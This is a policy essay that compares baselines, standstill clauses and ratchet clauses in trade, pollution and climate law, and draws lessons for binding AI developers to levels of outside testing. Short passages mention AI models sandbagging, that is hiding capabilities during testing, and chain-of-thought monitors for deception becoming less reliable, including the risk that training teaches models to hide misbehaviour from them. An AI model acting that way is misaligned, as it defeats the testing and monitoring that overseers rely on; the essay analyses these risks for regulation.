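There were still good reasons to start from 1988. No company could have raised its 1988 releases in response to a programme that began in 1991, and a company that had cleaned up early got credit for it. A 1988 baseline is fine for finding out whether pollution has halved, but to tell whether the programme caused the reduction, one has to start from 1990 and compare with chemicals and companies outside the programme.

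Those comparisons are fairly favourable to the programme. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% and releases of other chemicals in the inventory by 25%, although both had fallen at nearly the same rate in the previous two years. Part of the difference comes from the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which the United States banned production of two of the 17 because they destroy the ozone layer. Releases of the other 15 still fell by 40%. But the agency had chosen chemicals that new clean-air legislation was about to regulate, so companies had another reason to cut them. The companies that joined had also been cutting their releases faster before the programme began, by 21% from 1988 to 1990 compared with 7% for the rest. The programme probably had some effect, but neither the 55% fall nor the 47% fall measures it.

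An outcome such as pounds released also changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's efforts to reduce it. A factory usually pollutes less when it makes less, for example. According to GAO, when the agency surveyed more than 1,200 facilities about changes in their waste, nearly 70% attributed some of the rise or fall in their emissions to changes in production.

The agency was less strict with individual companies than with the national total. Each could set its own goal and choose 1988 or any later year as its baseline. Some promised cuts relative to production, and some gave no number. EPA could check the pledges of only 779 of the 1,294 participating companies against 1988, and found that 593 of those companies had met theirs. If a law let each AI developer choose its own unit and reference date, the regulator would probably have the same difficulty checking compliance.

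### Brazil's revised base year

In 2015 Brazil promised to emit 37% less greenhouse gas in 2025 than it had in 2005, and gave an indicative target of a 43% cut by 2030. The base year was convenient because emissions in 2005 were high compared with 2000 and 2010, as ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Brazil's emissions* notes. By 2012 they were 41% below the 2005 level. Carbon Brief's *Brazil's climate pledge represents slight increase on current emissions* pointed out that Brazil could therefore keep its promise for 2025 while its emissions rose from 1.2 to 1.3 billion tonnes.

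In December 2020 Brazil confirmed both percentages, but its new pledge used a new national inventory that had raised the estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.10 to 2.84 billion tonnes. A 43% cut leaves 57% of the base-year amount, so the emissions allowed in 2030 rose from 0.57 × 2.10 = 1.20 billion tonnes to 0.57 × 2.84 = 1.62 billion, an increase of about 420 million tonnes a year. The limit for 2025 rose in the same way, from 1.32 to 1.79 billion. To stay at 1.20 billion tonnes in 2030, Brazil would have had to promise a cut of 58%.

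Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* also put the increase at over 400 million tonnes. It noted that the earlier pledge had translated the percentages into tonnes and the new one did not. It judged that Brazil had broken the Paris Agreement's requirement for each pledge to go further than the last, although the percentages had not changed.

Brazil did not have to falsify any data to do this. Even Observatório do Clima (2020), a Brazilian advocacy group that called the change a carbon "trick maneuver", accepted that the higher figure came from better methods of estimating emissions from land use. Keeping the same percentage would leave the target as strict as before only if those methods raised the estimates for later years by the same 35% as for 2005. In that case, 1.20 billion tonnes on the old count would equal 1.62 billion on the new one. But Climate Action Tracker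 calculated that the new limits were well above the emissions it expected under existing policies, which suggests that the target had become looser in practice.

Brazil changed the figures twice more. The table gives emissions in billions of tonnes, with the 2005 estimates from Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC* (2023):

| Pledge | Estimate for 2005 | Promised cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
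|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 |
| December 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 |
| November 2021 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| November 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.20 |

The 2021 pledge looked more ambitious than the original but was weaker, as Observatório do Clima told Spring (2021). In 2023 the government returned to its original limits and stated them in tonnes, so another revision of the 2005 estimate would change the percentage but not the limit. Its pledge for 2035 is also in tonnes, with a range of 0.85 to 1.05 billion. According to the Talanoa Institute (2024), only the weaker end, 1.05 billion, counts for tracking progress.

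Revising a baseline is sometimes harmless. Companies in the 33/50 programme could correct their reports for any year at any time, and the 1988 total rose by less than 1%, from 1,486 million pounds in GAO's audit to 1,496 million in the agency's final record. The agency used the corrected data for every year. It also kept the original reporting categories after the inventory began collecting data on waste sent for recycling.

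A company could apply Brazil's method to testing days. Suppose testers spent 2 of the 10 days in the first example getting their accounts to work. Excluding those 2 days lowers the baseline to 8, which is fair if the company also excludes set-up time in later years. If it still counts set-up time in later years, it can give testers 8 days the following year, 2 of them for set-up, and appear to comply while providing only 6 days of real testing.

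### When the number stops tracking the danger

Even if nobody manipulates a baseline, it can stop measuring what matters. Lawmakers want testers to find dangers in time, and they count days because days are easy to count. The number of days is a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure, and it is useful as long as it tracks what it stands for. The law will keep enforcing the number even if it stops tracking that goal, which can happen because the technology changes or because companies learn to meet the number without doing what it was meant to ensure.

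*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how this happened to US export controls on supercomputers. The controls were meant to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 they covered any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercially available computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the threshold in six steps to 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines no longer achieved much, but the government kept it until 2006.

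Companies can also speed up the process. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions there until the government tightened the rule a year later. The 33/50 programme had a similar loophole. Companies reported on only about 320 of the roughly 70,000 chemicals in commercial use, so a factory could have lowered its total without making anyone safer by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as toxic. GAO raised this possibility but did not show how often it happened.

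Adding up the pounds of all 17 chemicals also hid differences between them. In 1996, according to EPA, the total fell by nearly 11% while the figure for lead rose from 45 to 55 million pounds.

The most common proxy in AI policy is the amount of computing used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer remarkable. A simple image-recognition model that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, according to the article.

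Unlike pounds of toluene, days of testing can mislead as a measure because a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. A system might conceal its dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and Stelling and colleagues list this among the features that set AI apart from older industries. Ten days of testing such a model would still count as ten days, even if the tests missed those capabilities.

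### Precise or broad

A precise baseline, such as "10 working days for each new model", is more likely to fail in this way than a broad one, such as "outside testing adequate to the model's risks". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses a comparison from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

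A law can fail because it is too precise. In 1992 Congress regulated home copying of digital music, but it defined the recordings covered so precisely that it excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Less than six years later, a court found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, and the law became obsolete. Broad wording can cause problems too. Read literally, the US law against unauthorised computer access makes it a crime to share a password with a partner, and prosecutors brought several doubtful cases before courts narrowed it. Yet the article considers the main US antitrust law a success, even though it bans contracts "in restraint of trade" in very general terms.

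Broad wording weakens a rule against regression more than most rules, because the rule depends on comparing two periods. A company that cuts testing from 12 days to 6 can argue that its testers now have better tools and that the testing is as adequate as before. The company may be right, and a regulator with no evidence of its own will find it hard to disagree. Even a company's own wording can lead to disputes. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

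It makes sense to base penalties on precise counts and to review those counts against a broader standard. A company should be able to work out beforehand whether it will owe a fine, and it can if the rule refers to days, the share of releases tested and the version testers receive. Regular reviews can then check whether those numbers are still meaningful. The article recommends such reviews, along with a statement of purpose in the law's text, though it concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

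Under a precise rule that covered updates, the company in the first example would immediately be in breach over its three untested updates. The 10 days of testing it gave a far more capable model would not be a breach, but at the next review the company would have to explain why 10 days were still enough, and the regulator could ask for more on the following model.

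## Standstill clauses in trade, labour and environmental law

Once a law has fixed a company's baseline, the simplest duty it can impose is not to fall below that baseline. Governments have made promises of this kind to one another for decades, first about import taxes and later about regulation, labour rights and the environment. Some of these promises are easy to enforce, but others are so hard to enforce that the United States lost the first labour case it brought under a trade agreement, even though the arbitrators agreed that Guatemala, the defendant, had left its own courts' orders unenforced.

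### Tariff bindings

A tariff is a tax on imports. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, has a schedule that lists products and the highest tariff it may charge on each. This maximum is the bound rate, and the tariff the member actually charges is the applied rate.

A country with a bound rate of 30% on bicycles and an applied rate of 10% may triple its tariff without breaking any promise. If it charges 31%, other members only have to compare two numbers to see the breach. According to the World Bank's *Types of Tariffs*, they can then take the country to dispute settlement, and if it still does not lower the tariff, they can ask for compensation in the form of higher tariffs of their own.

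The binding is therefore a standstill at 30%, and it does not preserve the 10% that importers pay now. Trade economists call the gap between the two rates the binding overhang, and it can be large. In 2007 the Philippines had an average bound rate of 21.3% and an average applied rate of 9.1%, according to IIEP (2007), a research institute at George Washington University. Only 67% of its goods had a bound rate, and it could set any tariff on the rest. Morocco has bound rates for all its products, while Cameroon, with an average applied tariff of 17.9%, has them for only 0.2%, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries*.

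Governments deliberately leave a gap between the tariffs they apply and the maximum they have committed to. *Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015) describes this gap as policy flexibility and finds that its size varies substantially between countries and sectors. The gap leaves traders unable to tell what tariff they will face next year.

An AI developer that negotiated its own bound level would probably want the same room between that level and its current practice. A law that covered only some kinds of model would leave the others unbound, like Cameroon's unbound products.

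### Lists of existing restrictions

Governments also restrict foreign banks, law firms and hospitals, but through ownership limits, licences and nationality rules, so there is often no single rate to bind. Agreements on trade in services use lists instead.

Under one method, the positive list, a country opens only the sectors it names and writes down the limits it wants to keep. The WTO's services agreement works this way. These limits need not match the country's current laws, so it can reserve the right to be stricter than it is now, which recreates the overhang.

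Under a negative list, by contrast, every sector is open unless the country lists an exception. Agreements that use negative lists typically have two annexes, according to the European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*. Annex I lists existing laws that restrict foreign suppliers. Annex II lists sectors in which the government keeps the right to add restrictions later, even if it has none today. The WTO's *RTA Provisions Glossary* defines a standstill provision as one that requires countries to list the restrictions that exist when they draw up their schedules, so that their commitments start from current regulation.

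For example, a country might list in Annex I a law limiting foreign ownership of private hospitals to 49%, list broadcasting in Annex II, and not mention accountancy in either annex.

| New law | Does the standstill allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the hospital limit from 49% to 30% | No | It is stricter than the listed law |
| Raises the hospital limit from 49% to 60% | Yes | It is less restrictive |
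| Limits foreign ownership of accountancy firms to 49% | No | The country listed no restriction on accountancy |
| Bans foreign owners from broadcasting | Yes | The country reserved this freedom in Annex II |

If the country did raise the hospital limit to 60%, it could return to 49% later, unless the agreement also had a ratchet clause.

The Annex I list serves as the baseline because it records the level of restriction on the day the countries agreed to stand still. Each entry names the sector, the law and the obligation it conflicts with, and briefly describes the restriction, so an official can compare a new law with the entry. Governments also have a strong reason to list every restriction, because omitting one puts them in breach as soon as the agreement takes effect. AI companies have the opposite incentive under a law that binds them to what they disclose, since the regulator can't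 hold a company to security practices it hasn't disclosed.

Some agreements bind existing restrictions without listing them. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 let Canada's provinces keep their restrictions this way, so a foreign company could not learn from the agreement what they were. Canada first listed provincial measures in detail in its agreement with the EU, which took effect provisionally in 2017. A law that required AI developers to "maintain current security" without recording what that security was would have the same problem as the 1994 agreement.

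### The G20 pledge

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. They later extended the promise several times. The promise was stricter than a tariff binding in one respect. The country in the first example would break it by raising its bicycle tariff from 10% to 15%, even though the new tariff would be well within its bound rate.

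Staff at the WTO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the UN's trade and development body monitored the pledge and published regular reports on the restrictions that governments added and lifted. The number in force grew because governments kept adding restrictions faster than they removed old ones.

The monitors of the G20 pledge could not penalise anyone. If a new restriction also broke a WTO rule, other members could bring a case under that rule, but the pledge itself gave them no right to retaliate. The White House Accord leaves AI companies in much the same position. The G20 at least had outsiders counting new restrictions, although a count gives a minor customs formality the same weight as a large tariff.

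### The EU–UK rules on labour and the environment

Most trade clauses protect foreign suppliers from new restrictions, but some protect workers or nature from weaker rules. Many of these are mild. The WTO describes a common type in which countries merely recognise that it is inappropriate to encourage trade by weakening their labour laws.

When the UK left, the EU wanted firmer terms because its negotiators feared that Britain would relax its labour and environmental rules and let its companies undercut European ones. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the two sides signed at the end of 2020, therefore has non-regression clauses on both subjects. The labour clause, quoted in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, forbids either side to "weaken or reduce" its protections "in a manner affecting trade or investment" below their level at the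 end of Britain's transition out of the EU. IPPR's *What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers’ rights?* gives that date as 31 December 2020.

This is a good baseline date because lawyers can look up what the law was on that day, and because EU law applied in Britain until then, which left it little room to lower its protections in advance. The clause also treats a failure to enforce the law as a way of weakening it. Otherwise, a government could weaken labour protections by dismissing the inspectors without changing any law.

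But weakening a protection is a breach only if it also affects trade or investment. Britain's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 illustrates this limit. The act let ministers set minimum services during strikes in health, education, transport and other fields, and let employers name staff who had to work. When the EU raised concerns in October 2023, Britain replied that the act complied with the agreement and did not affect trade or investment.

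Britain has since repealed the act, so no panel will decide who was right. *The Level Playing Field and Determining Trade Impact under Trade Agreements* (Gluer, 2025) concludes that an EU case would have been difficult because the act mostly concerned public services, where European competitors are hard to identify. Gluer argues that the clauses are better suited to disputes about unfair competition than to protecting workers for their own sake. When she wrote the article, neither side had formally invoked them.

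If one side brought a case, the two sides would first consult and could then go to a panel of experts. The losing side could choose how to comply. If it did not comply, the other side could suspend some of its own obligations under the agreement, up to the value of the harm.

The agreement also allows "rebalancing" measures, probably tariffs, when the two sides' rules differ enough to materially affect trade. This goes beyond a standstill because a side that had weakened none of its rules could face tariffs if the other raised its standards.

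### The case against Guatemala

Gluer expects any panel interpreting "in a manner affecting trade" to look at the one case that examined the phrase in depth. The case arose under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries, and concerned a clause that requires each country to enforce its labour laws effectively. The clause is therefore closer to a duty to keep a current promise than to a ban on weakening it, but proving a breach of a standstill would be just as difficult.

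Unions complained about Guatemala in 2008, and the United States requested an arbitration panel in August 2011. In April 2013, the two governments signed a plan to improve enforcement. According to ILRF's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of the plan, and the United States restarted the case in September 2014. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions' complaint.

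The main claim concerned workers dismissed for trying to organise. Guatemalan law required a judge to order reinstatement within 24 hours of a complaint and to increase the penalty if the employer disobeyed. Judges had ordered the employers to reinstate the workers, but the courts did not enforce the orders.

To win, the United States had to prove a failure to enforce the law effectively, a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", and an effect on trade between the parties, all after the agreement took effect. It succeeded on the first point, as the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) found failures affecting 74 workers at eight worksites. The panel required enough enforcement for employers generally to comply and to expect their competitors to comply too, rather than perfect enforcement.

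On the second point, the panel looked for connected behaviour rather than isolated lapses, and it rejected Guatemala's argument that the behaviour had to be deliberate. It doubted whether eight worksites in about five years were enough, but assumed for the sake of argument that they were and went on to consider trade.

The two governments disagreed on what counted as an effect on trade. The United States argued that weak enforcement lowers an employer's costs, so it affects competition whenever that employer trades. Guatemala wanted proof of an actual and intended trade effect, and suggested comparing import prices. The panel rejected both positions. It thought the American reading would make the words "affecting trade" almost meaningless. It also pointed out that import prices might not reveal an effect, because an employer might keep the savings as profit, and currency movements or material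 costs could hide any change in price. It asked instead whether weak enforcement had given "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The advantage did not have to be large, and the United States did not have to measure it exactly.

That sounds lenient, yet the evidence met the test for only one of the eight employers:

| Employer | What the evidence established | What the panel still needed |
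|---|---|---|
| Four port companies | Exporters used the port where the companies worked | Evidence that savings reached exporters and were large enough to matter |
| Fribo, a clothing maker | It exported, and had unlawfully dismissed 15 workers, who got their jobs back after about three months | Evidence that the delay had hurt efforts to organise |
| Alianza, a clothing maker | It exported, and had unlawfully dismissed one worker | Evidence that one dismissal had weakened the whole workforce |
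| Solesa, a rubber plantation | A worker said that it produced rubber for export | Evidence that it exported to a CAFTA-DR country |
| Avandia, a clothing maker | It exported, and had dismissed all nine leaders of a new union | Nothing more |

The proof could require many steps, as it did for the port companies. They loaded ships and exported nothing themselves, so the United States had to show that their labour costs affected their customers' competitiveness. According to US customs records, five clothing makers had shipped $44 million of goods from the port. But 15 companies loaded ships there, and witnesses linked only one of the four in the case to exports to the United States, and those exports were bananas. The panel had no evidence of how much loading costs mattered to exporters. A semi-public port authority also stood between the loading companies and the exporters, and nobody had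 shown that the loading companies competed with one another. They might therefore have kept any savings instead of passing them on.

In Avandia's case, the panel inferred an advantage. The company had dismissed the union's entire provisional committee just as the union was trying to start bargaining. Nine months later, two of the nine leaders had been reinstated, in lesser jobs, and seven had not. The panel concluded that the dismissals must have removed the risk of a union for a substantial period.

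*The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017) quotes the panel's conclusion that the United States had not proven a course of inaction that affected trade. One employer was not enough to establish such a course. A second claim, about labour inspections, failed because the United States had not proven enough failures to amount to a course of conduct.

The US trade representative's office said the panel had "incorrectly concluded" that the violations did not affect trade, according to Inside Trade's *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect*. Gluer argues that the panel announced a test about competition and then asked for the kind of cost evidence that belongs in disputes over subsidies. The panel's complaint that it could not work out the unpaid wages "even approximately" gives this argument some support. But some of the missing evidence was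 fairly ordinary, such as a statement from a union organiser on how the dismissals at the clothing makers had affected organising. The panel said such a statement could have helped, but the United States did not submit one.

Employers held the information about their own costs, and the panel had no power to make them disclose it. This information was relevant because of the words "affecting trade". In a later dispute, a panel held that South Korea's duty to respect freedom of association under its agreement with the EU did not depend on proof of a trade effect. That duty was in a separate article that did not contain those words.

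### What carries over to AI companies

The Guatemalan case is a better guide to AI than tariff bindings. Tariffs and ownership limits appear in published laws, so a complainant can find a breach by reading them. The enforcement of court orders and outside testing are practices, so reading the law does not show whether they happen. To learn how long testers had access to a model, or which version they saw, a regulator needs records from the laboratory or the testers. It should not also have to prove that less testing gave the company a commercial advantage, because the law's purpose is to find dangers before release.

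Trade clauses also mostly keep markets open. A services standstill stops a government from adding certain restrictions, whereas an AI standstill would stop a company from removing safeguards. As a result, a government that leaves a restriction off its list loses that restriction, but a company that leaves a safeguard off its list becomes free to drop it. To give the company the same incentive to disclose honestly, a drafter has to list the exceptions and require the safeguard everywhere else.

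Trade law's enforcement method is the hardest part to transfer. When a country raises a tariff above its bound rate, foreign exporters lose sales and their governments can respond with tariffs of their own. When an AI company shortens its testing, its competitors lose little unless the earlier release gives the company an advantage. They could respond by shortening their own testing, but that would make safety worse. Because competitors have no safe way to retaliate, the law has to give someone else the right to act.

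### A model standstill clause

The following clause applies these lessons to outside testing before release:

> A developer shall not release a covered model until independent testers have had access to a near-final version for at least the number of working days stated in the developer's Schedule. That number shall be the developer's average for the two years before publication of this bill. The Schedule shall also list each kind of release that the developer did not submit to outside testing in those years, and this clause does not apply to those kinds. The developer must use the testers' log to prove that it complied. A breach requires no proof of harm, intent or commercial advantage. The regulator may accept another measure if the developer shows that it protects at least as well. The regulator, or a tester whose access the developer cut short, may ask a court to stop the release.

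The wording "shall not release … until" ties the duty to the model's release, which everyone can see. It also allows a court to act before the public has the model. A duty to "maintain testing practices" would leave the parties arguing about when the company had broken it.

The law needs to define "independent testers" elsewhere, and the definition should at least exclude the developer's business partners. The phrase "near-final version" stops a company from giving testers an early version for the required time and then releasing something different.

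The "number of working days" works like a bound tariff, because anyone with the Schedule and the log can compare the two numbers. It is the developer's "average for the two years before publication", so it binds the company to its actual past practice and leaves no overhang. The company in the earlier example, which tested for 12 and 10 days before the bill appeared and 6 days afterwards, would have 11 in its Schedule.

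The list of releases "that it did not submit to outside testing" is modelled on Annex I. A company that did not test small updates can list them and continue as before. If it leaves them out, they fall under "all other releases" and it has to start testing them. The company therefore has a reason to tell the regulator exactly which releases it does not test. Its lawyers will probably also ask for an equivalent of Annex II, which would let it exempt future products such as "research previews". The clause does not include one, because a company could attach that label to almost anything.

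The words "must prove compliance with the testers' log" put the burden of proof on the party that controls access to the model. In the Guatemalan case, the burden was on the complainant, even though the employers had the records. The next sentence, on "harm, intent or commercial advantage", removes the questions that took up much of that case. A developer that fell one day short would still be in breach, but a court could consider the size of the shortfall when choosing a remedy.

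The phrase "another measure" allows for better methods, through what lawyers call an equivalence clause. If new tools let testers do in 5 days what used to take 11, the company can apply to use them, but it has to show that they protect at least as well as the old ones.

The last sentence lets either a tester who has lost access or the regulator go straight to court. The Guatemalan unions, by contrast, had to persuade a government to bring their case and then wait for it to finish. The regulator needs the same right as testers because those who depend on developers for future work may hesitate to sue.

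The clause has one serious gap. A developer that has never allowed outside testing gets a Schedule that lists zero days, and so does a new company with no earlier releases. Both can release without outside testing, while a more careful competitor has to keep giving its testers 11 days. A legislator could set a minimum of, say, five days for everyone, but would have to judge how much testing is enough, because these companies have no past practice to base the number on.

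## Ratchet clauses in trade, pollution and climate law

Under a standstill, a company whose Schedule lists 11 days of testing could test its next model for 20 days and then return to 11 for the following one. A ratchet clause would require at least 20 days for every model after the first increase. Trade negotiators, water regulators and climate diplomats have all tried to make improvements permanent, and their approaches differ mainly in how they treat a party that has a good reason to return to a lower standard.

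### The trade ratchet

The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a country that promises in a trade agreement to allow 30% foreign ownership of domestic companies, and later decides on its own to allow 40%. From then on, it may not return to 30%. Nobody has to negotiate the new limit, and the country's partners owe it nothing in return.

Governments often keep opening their markets after they sign an agreement, so the gap between what they promised and what they do grows, as it has under the WTO's services agreement since the 1990s. A standstill does not close this gap, but a ratchet clause does so each time a government relaxes one of the existing restrictions it listed in Annex I. The ratchet does not affect the sectors in Annex II, where the government kept the right to add restrictions.

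Negotiators sometimes delay the ratchet or leave it out. In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries, the ratchet on investment rules starts five years after the agreement takes effect, and five of the countries are exempt from it. Australia's 2015 agreement with China binds Australia's existing restrictions on services but has no ratchet for them, so Australia can try relaxing one and later restore it.

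### Automatic ratchets, reviews and promises of progression

People also use the word "ratchet" for rules that work quite differently from the Commission's example:

| Arrangement | What raises the minimum | What happens if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ratchet | The party's own improvement | The last improvement stays binding | Foreign ownership limits in trade agreements |
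| Periodic review | An official's decision, on a fixed schedule | The old minimum continues or lapses, depending on the rule | Renewal of US water pollution permits |
| Promise of progression | The party's next pledge, which should exceed its last | The old pledge stands, and others can complain | The Paris Agreement |

Of the three, only a promise of progression requires a company to keep improving. Under a periodic review, a company that tested one model for six weeks instead of four would not have to test later models for six weeks unless the regulator made the longer period binding.

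### The US rule against weaker water permits

A factory or sewage plant in the United States needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The permit limits each pollutant and lasts at most five years, so regulators regularly reconsider the limits. In 1987 Congress added section 402(o) to the Clean Water Act to stop regulators from loosening the limits at renewal, a practice American lawyers call backsliding.

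The U.S. Code's *National pollutant discharge elimination system* (2013) compares the limit in a new permit with the "comparable" limit in the previous one, not with actual discharges. Better performance therefore becomes binding only after a regulator writes it into a permit. For example, if a plant is allowed to discharge 60 milligrams of a pollutant per litre but discharges only 40, it can go back up to 60 without breaking its permit. But if the regulator sets the limit at 40 in the next permit, later permits may not exceed 40.

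EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010) explains that the ban covers two situations. In the first, the official writing a plant's permit has set a limit by professional judgement because no national standard exists for the industry. If EPA later issues a weaker national standard, the plant keeps its stricter limit. The second situation involves limits based on state standards, including those for the river's water quality, although section 303(d)(4) provides another way to relax these. A similar rule for AI would hold a careful company to its own level even after the government adopted a weaker standard for everyone else. The company would probably consider this unfair, but without such a rule a weak national standard could undo earlier, stronger commitments.

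The main exceptions in section 402(o) allow a weaker limit when:

- the plant has changed substantially since the last permit, in a way that justifies the weaker limit;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time (revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count);
- the regulator made a technical or legal mistake in setting a limit by professional judgement;
- events beyond the plant's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy;
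- the plant installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit.

In the last case, the new limit can be no weaker than the level the plant actually achieved. Under any of the exceptions, a relaxed limit must still meet current national standards and must not cause the river to violate its quality standard.

One of EPA's worked examples shows how this limits a request. A factory has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and wants 100, which is what it discharges now. The river does not meet its water quality standard, but new modelling indicates that it would if the factory discharged 75, so the limit can be raised only to 75. In another example, a sewage plant has been violating its limit on bacteria, and the state relaxes the rule behind that limit. The plant cannot get a weaker limit, because the river still does not meet its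 standard and a rule change does not count as new information.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

A discharger that wants a weaker limit must justify it. Minnesota's version of the rule, *Antibacksliding* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014), keeps the old limits in force unless the permit holder establishes that federal law allows weaker ones. The state agency decides after notifying the public and offering a chance for a hearing, and EPA can block the permit by objecting within 90 days. In states without an approved programme, EPA writes the permit.

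Once the regulator has agreed to a weaker limit, the burden falls on anyone who objects. A ranch in New Mexico learned this after EPA doubled the nitrogen that an upstream sewage plant could discharge, from 18.9 to 37.8 pounds a day. Nitrogen feeds algae, which clogged the ranch's equipment. The target for the river was still 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, but the state had changed its estimate of the river's flow. It had used the low flow that occurs for four days about once every three years, and it now used the median flow over a year, because algae respond to nutrients over a long period. More water can carry more nitrogen at the same concentration, so the total the river could accept rose from 27.2 to 84.8 pounds a day.

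Judge Briscoe (2021), in *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, rejected the ranch's challenge, finding under a very deferential standard of review that EPA had reasonably relied on the state's calculation. The reasoning about algae may well be sound. The state kept the old low-flow method for phosphorus, and the plant's phosphorus limit became stricter. Even so, the case exposes a gap in the rule. The exception for new information excludes revised test methods, but EPA relied on section 303(d)(4), which has no such exclusion, so a new method of calculation could double the limit. As with Brazil's climate pledge, the target stayed the same while the amount of pollution it allowed went up. Briscoe also held that the floor in section 402(o), which EPA's manual had described as absolute, does not apply to limits relaxed under section 303(d)(4), though she thought this permit would have met it anyway.

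A rule that compares old and new limits must also specify which terms are comparable. The city of Medford, Oregon, had a permit that banned any discharge contributing to a violation of the river's quality standards. Its new permit dropped the ban and added numerical limits that required the city to cut nitrogen by 75% and phosphorus by 80% from current levels. An environmental group called the omission backsliding. In April, Judge Egan (2026) held in *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. Department of Environmental Quality* that it was not. According to *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* (2026) by Stoel Rives, the law firm that represented the city, the ban was an open-ended duty about the state of the river, so removing it did not weaken any limit on what the plant discharged.

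The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in March 2025 that permits may not make a discharger responsible for the condition of the river. Beveridge & Diamond's *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026) reports that regulators in California, Washington and New England have been removing such terms. The river at Medford may be better off with the new limits, since it was officially classed as impaired while the old ban was in force. But a similar reading of an AI law could let a company delete a broad promise, such as never releasing a model whose risks it considers intolerable, as long as it kept the same number of testing days.

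### Progression under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a climate pledge every five years. Under Article 4, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Governments also review their collective progress every five years to inform the next round of pledges. A country may make its pledge more ambitious at any time.

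Each country chooses its own unit, base year and method, and largely decides for itself what counts as its highest ambition. This let Brazil repeat its percentage targets while allowing itself more emissions. The sentence on progression also uses "will", whereas the duty to submit pledges uses "shall", the usual word for a treaty obligation.

A country that ignores the principle faces no penalty. The agreement's expert committee promotes compliance but must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a pledge, but its rules bar it from examining the content of pledges in such cases. A country that submits a weaker pledge on time may therefore get less attention from the committee than one that submits nothing. Other governments and campaigners can still complain, and they did in Brazil's case. Brazil returned to its original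 limits in 2023, after a change of government, so it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. A country can also leave on a year's notice, and the United States has twice given notice.

The Paris Agreement's lack of penalties probably helped persuade almost every country to join. AI companies might accept a promise of progression for the same reason, but it would have the same weakness. A company could publish a longer safety framework each year and call that progress, and nobody would have the authority to reject that claim.

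### Locking in mistakes

The main objection to ratchets is that they make it hard to undo a change that turns out badly. Canada's National Union of Public and General Employees makes this argument about trade agreements in *Trade and Investment Agreements and the Threat to Public Services* (2020). If a government privatises a service and the result is poor, the union argues, the ratchet prevents a later government from reversing the decision, even if voters elected it to do so.

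Supporters of the agreements say that Canada listed health care and other social services in Annex II, where the ratchet does not apply. NUPGE responds that the exemption covers only services with a "public purpose", a term none of the agreements defines. The union points to Alberta, where the politician Jason Kenney opposed public ownership of medical laboratories partly because they do not treat patients. If governments disagree about whether a laboratory provides a public service, investors can too. NUPGE is campaigning against the agreements and does not cite a case in which a ratchet stopped a government from taking a service back. But it is right that the protection depends on words that a tribunal would have to interpret.

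Part of this objection applies to AI. A ratchet in an ordinary statute takes less power away from voters than one in a treaty, because the statute binds companies and the next legislature can amend it. But amending a law takes time, and a safety measure can become obsolete much faster than a privatised laboratory.

### When a bound measure stops working

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use a second model to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive the user. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this monitoring had become less reliable with its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a ratchet had bound a company to this monitoring before it released such a model.

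The effect would depend on what the law had made binding. If the company had to monitor all of its model's written reasoning, it could keep doing so and comply even though the monitor now missed more, and the regulator would not see the decline. If it had to catch 90% of the misbehaviour that testers stage, it would be in breach as soon as it used the new model, even if it monitored just as carefully as before. The regulator would then see the decline, but the company may be tempted to train the model until its reasoning looks harmless, which could teach the model to misbehave without writing anything suspicious.

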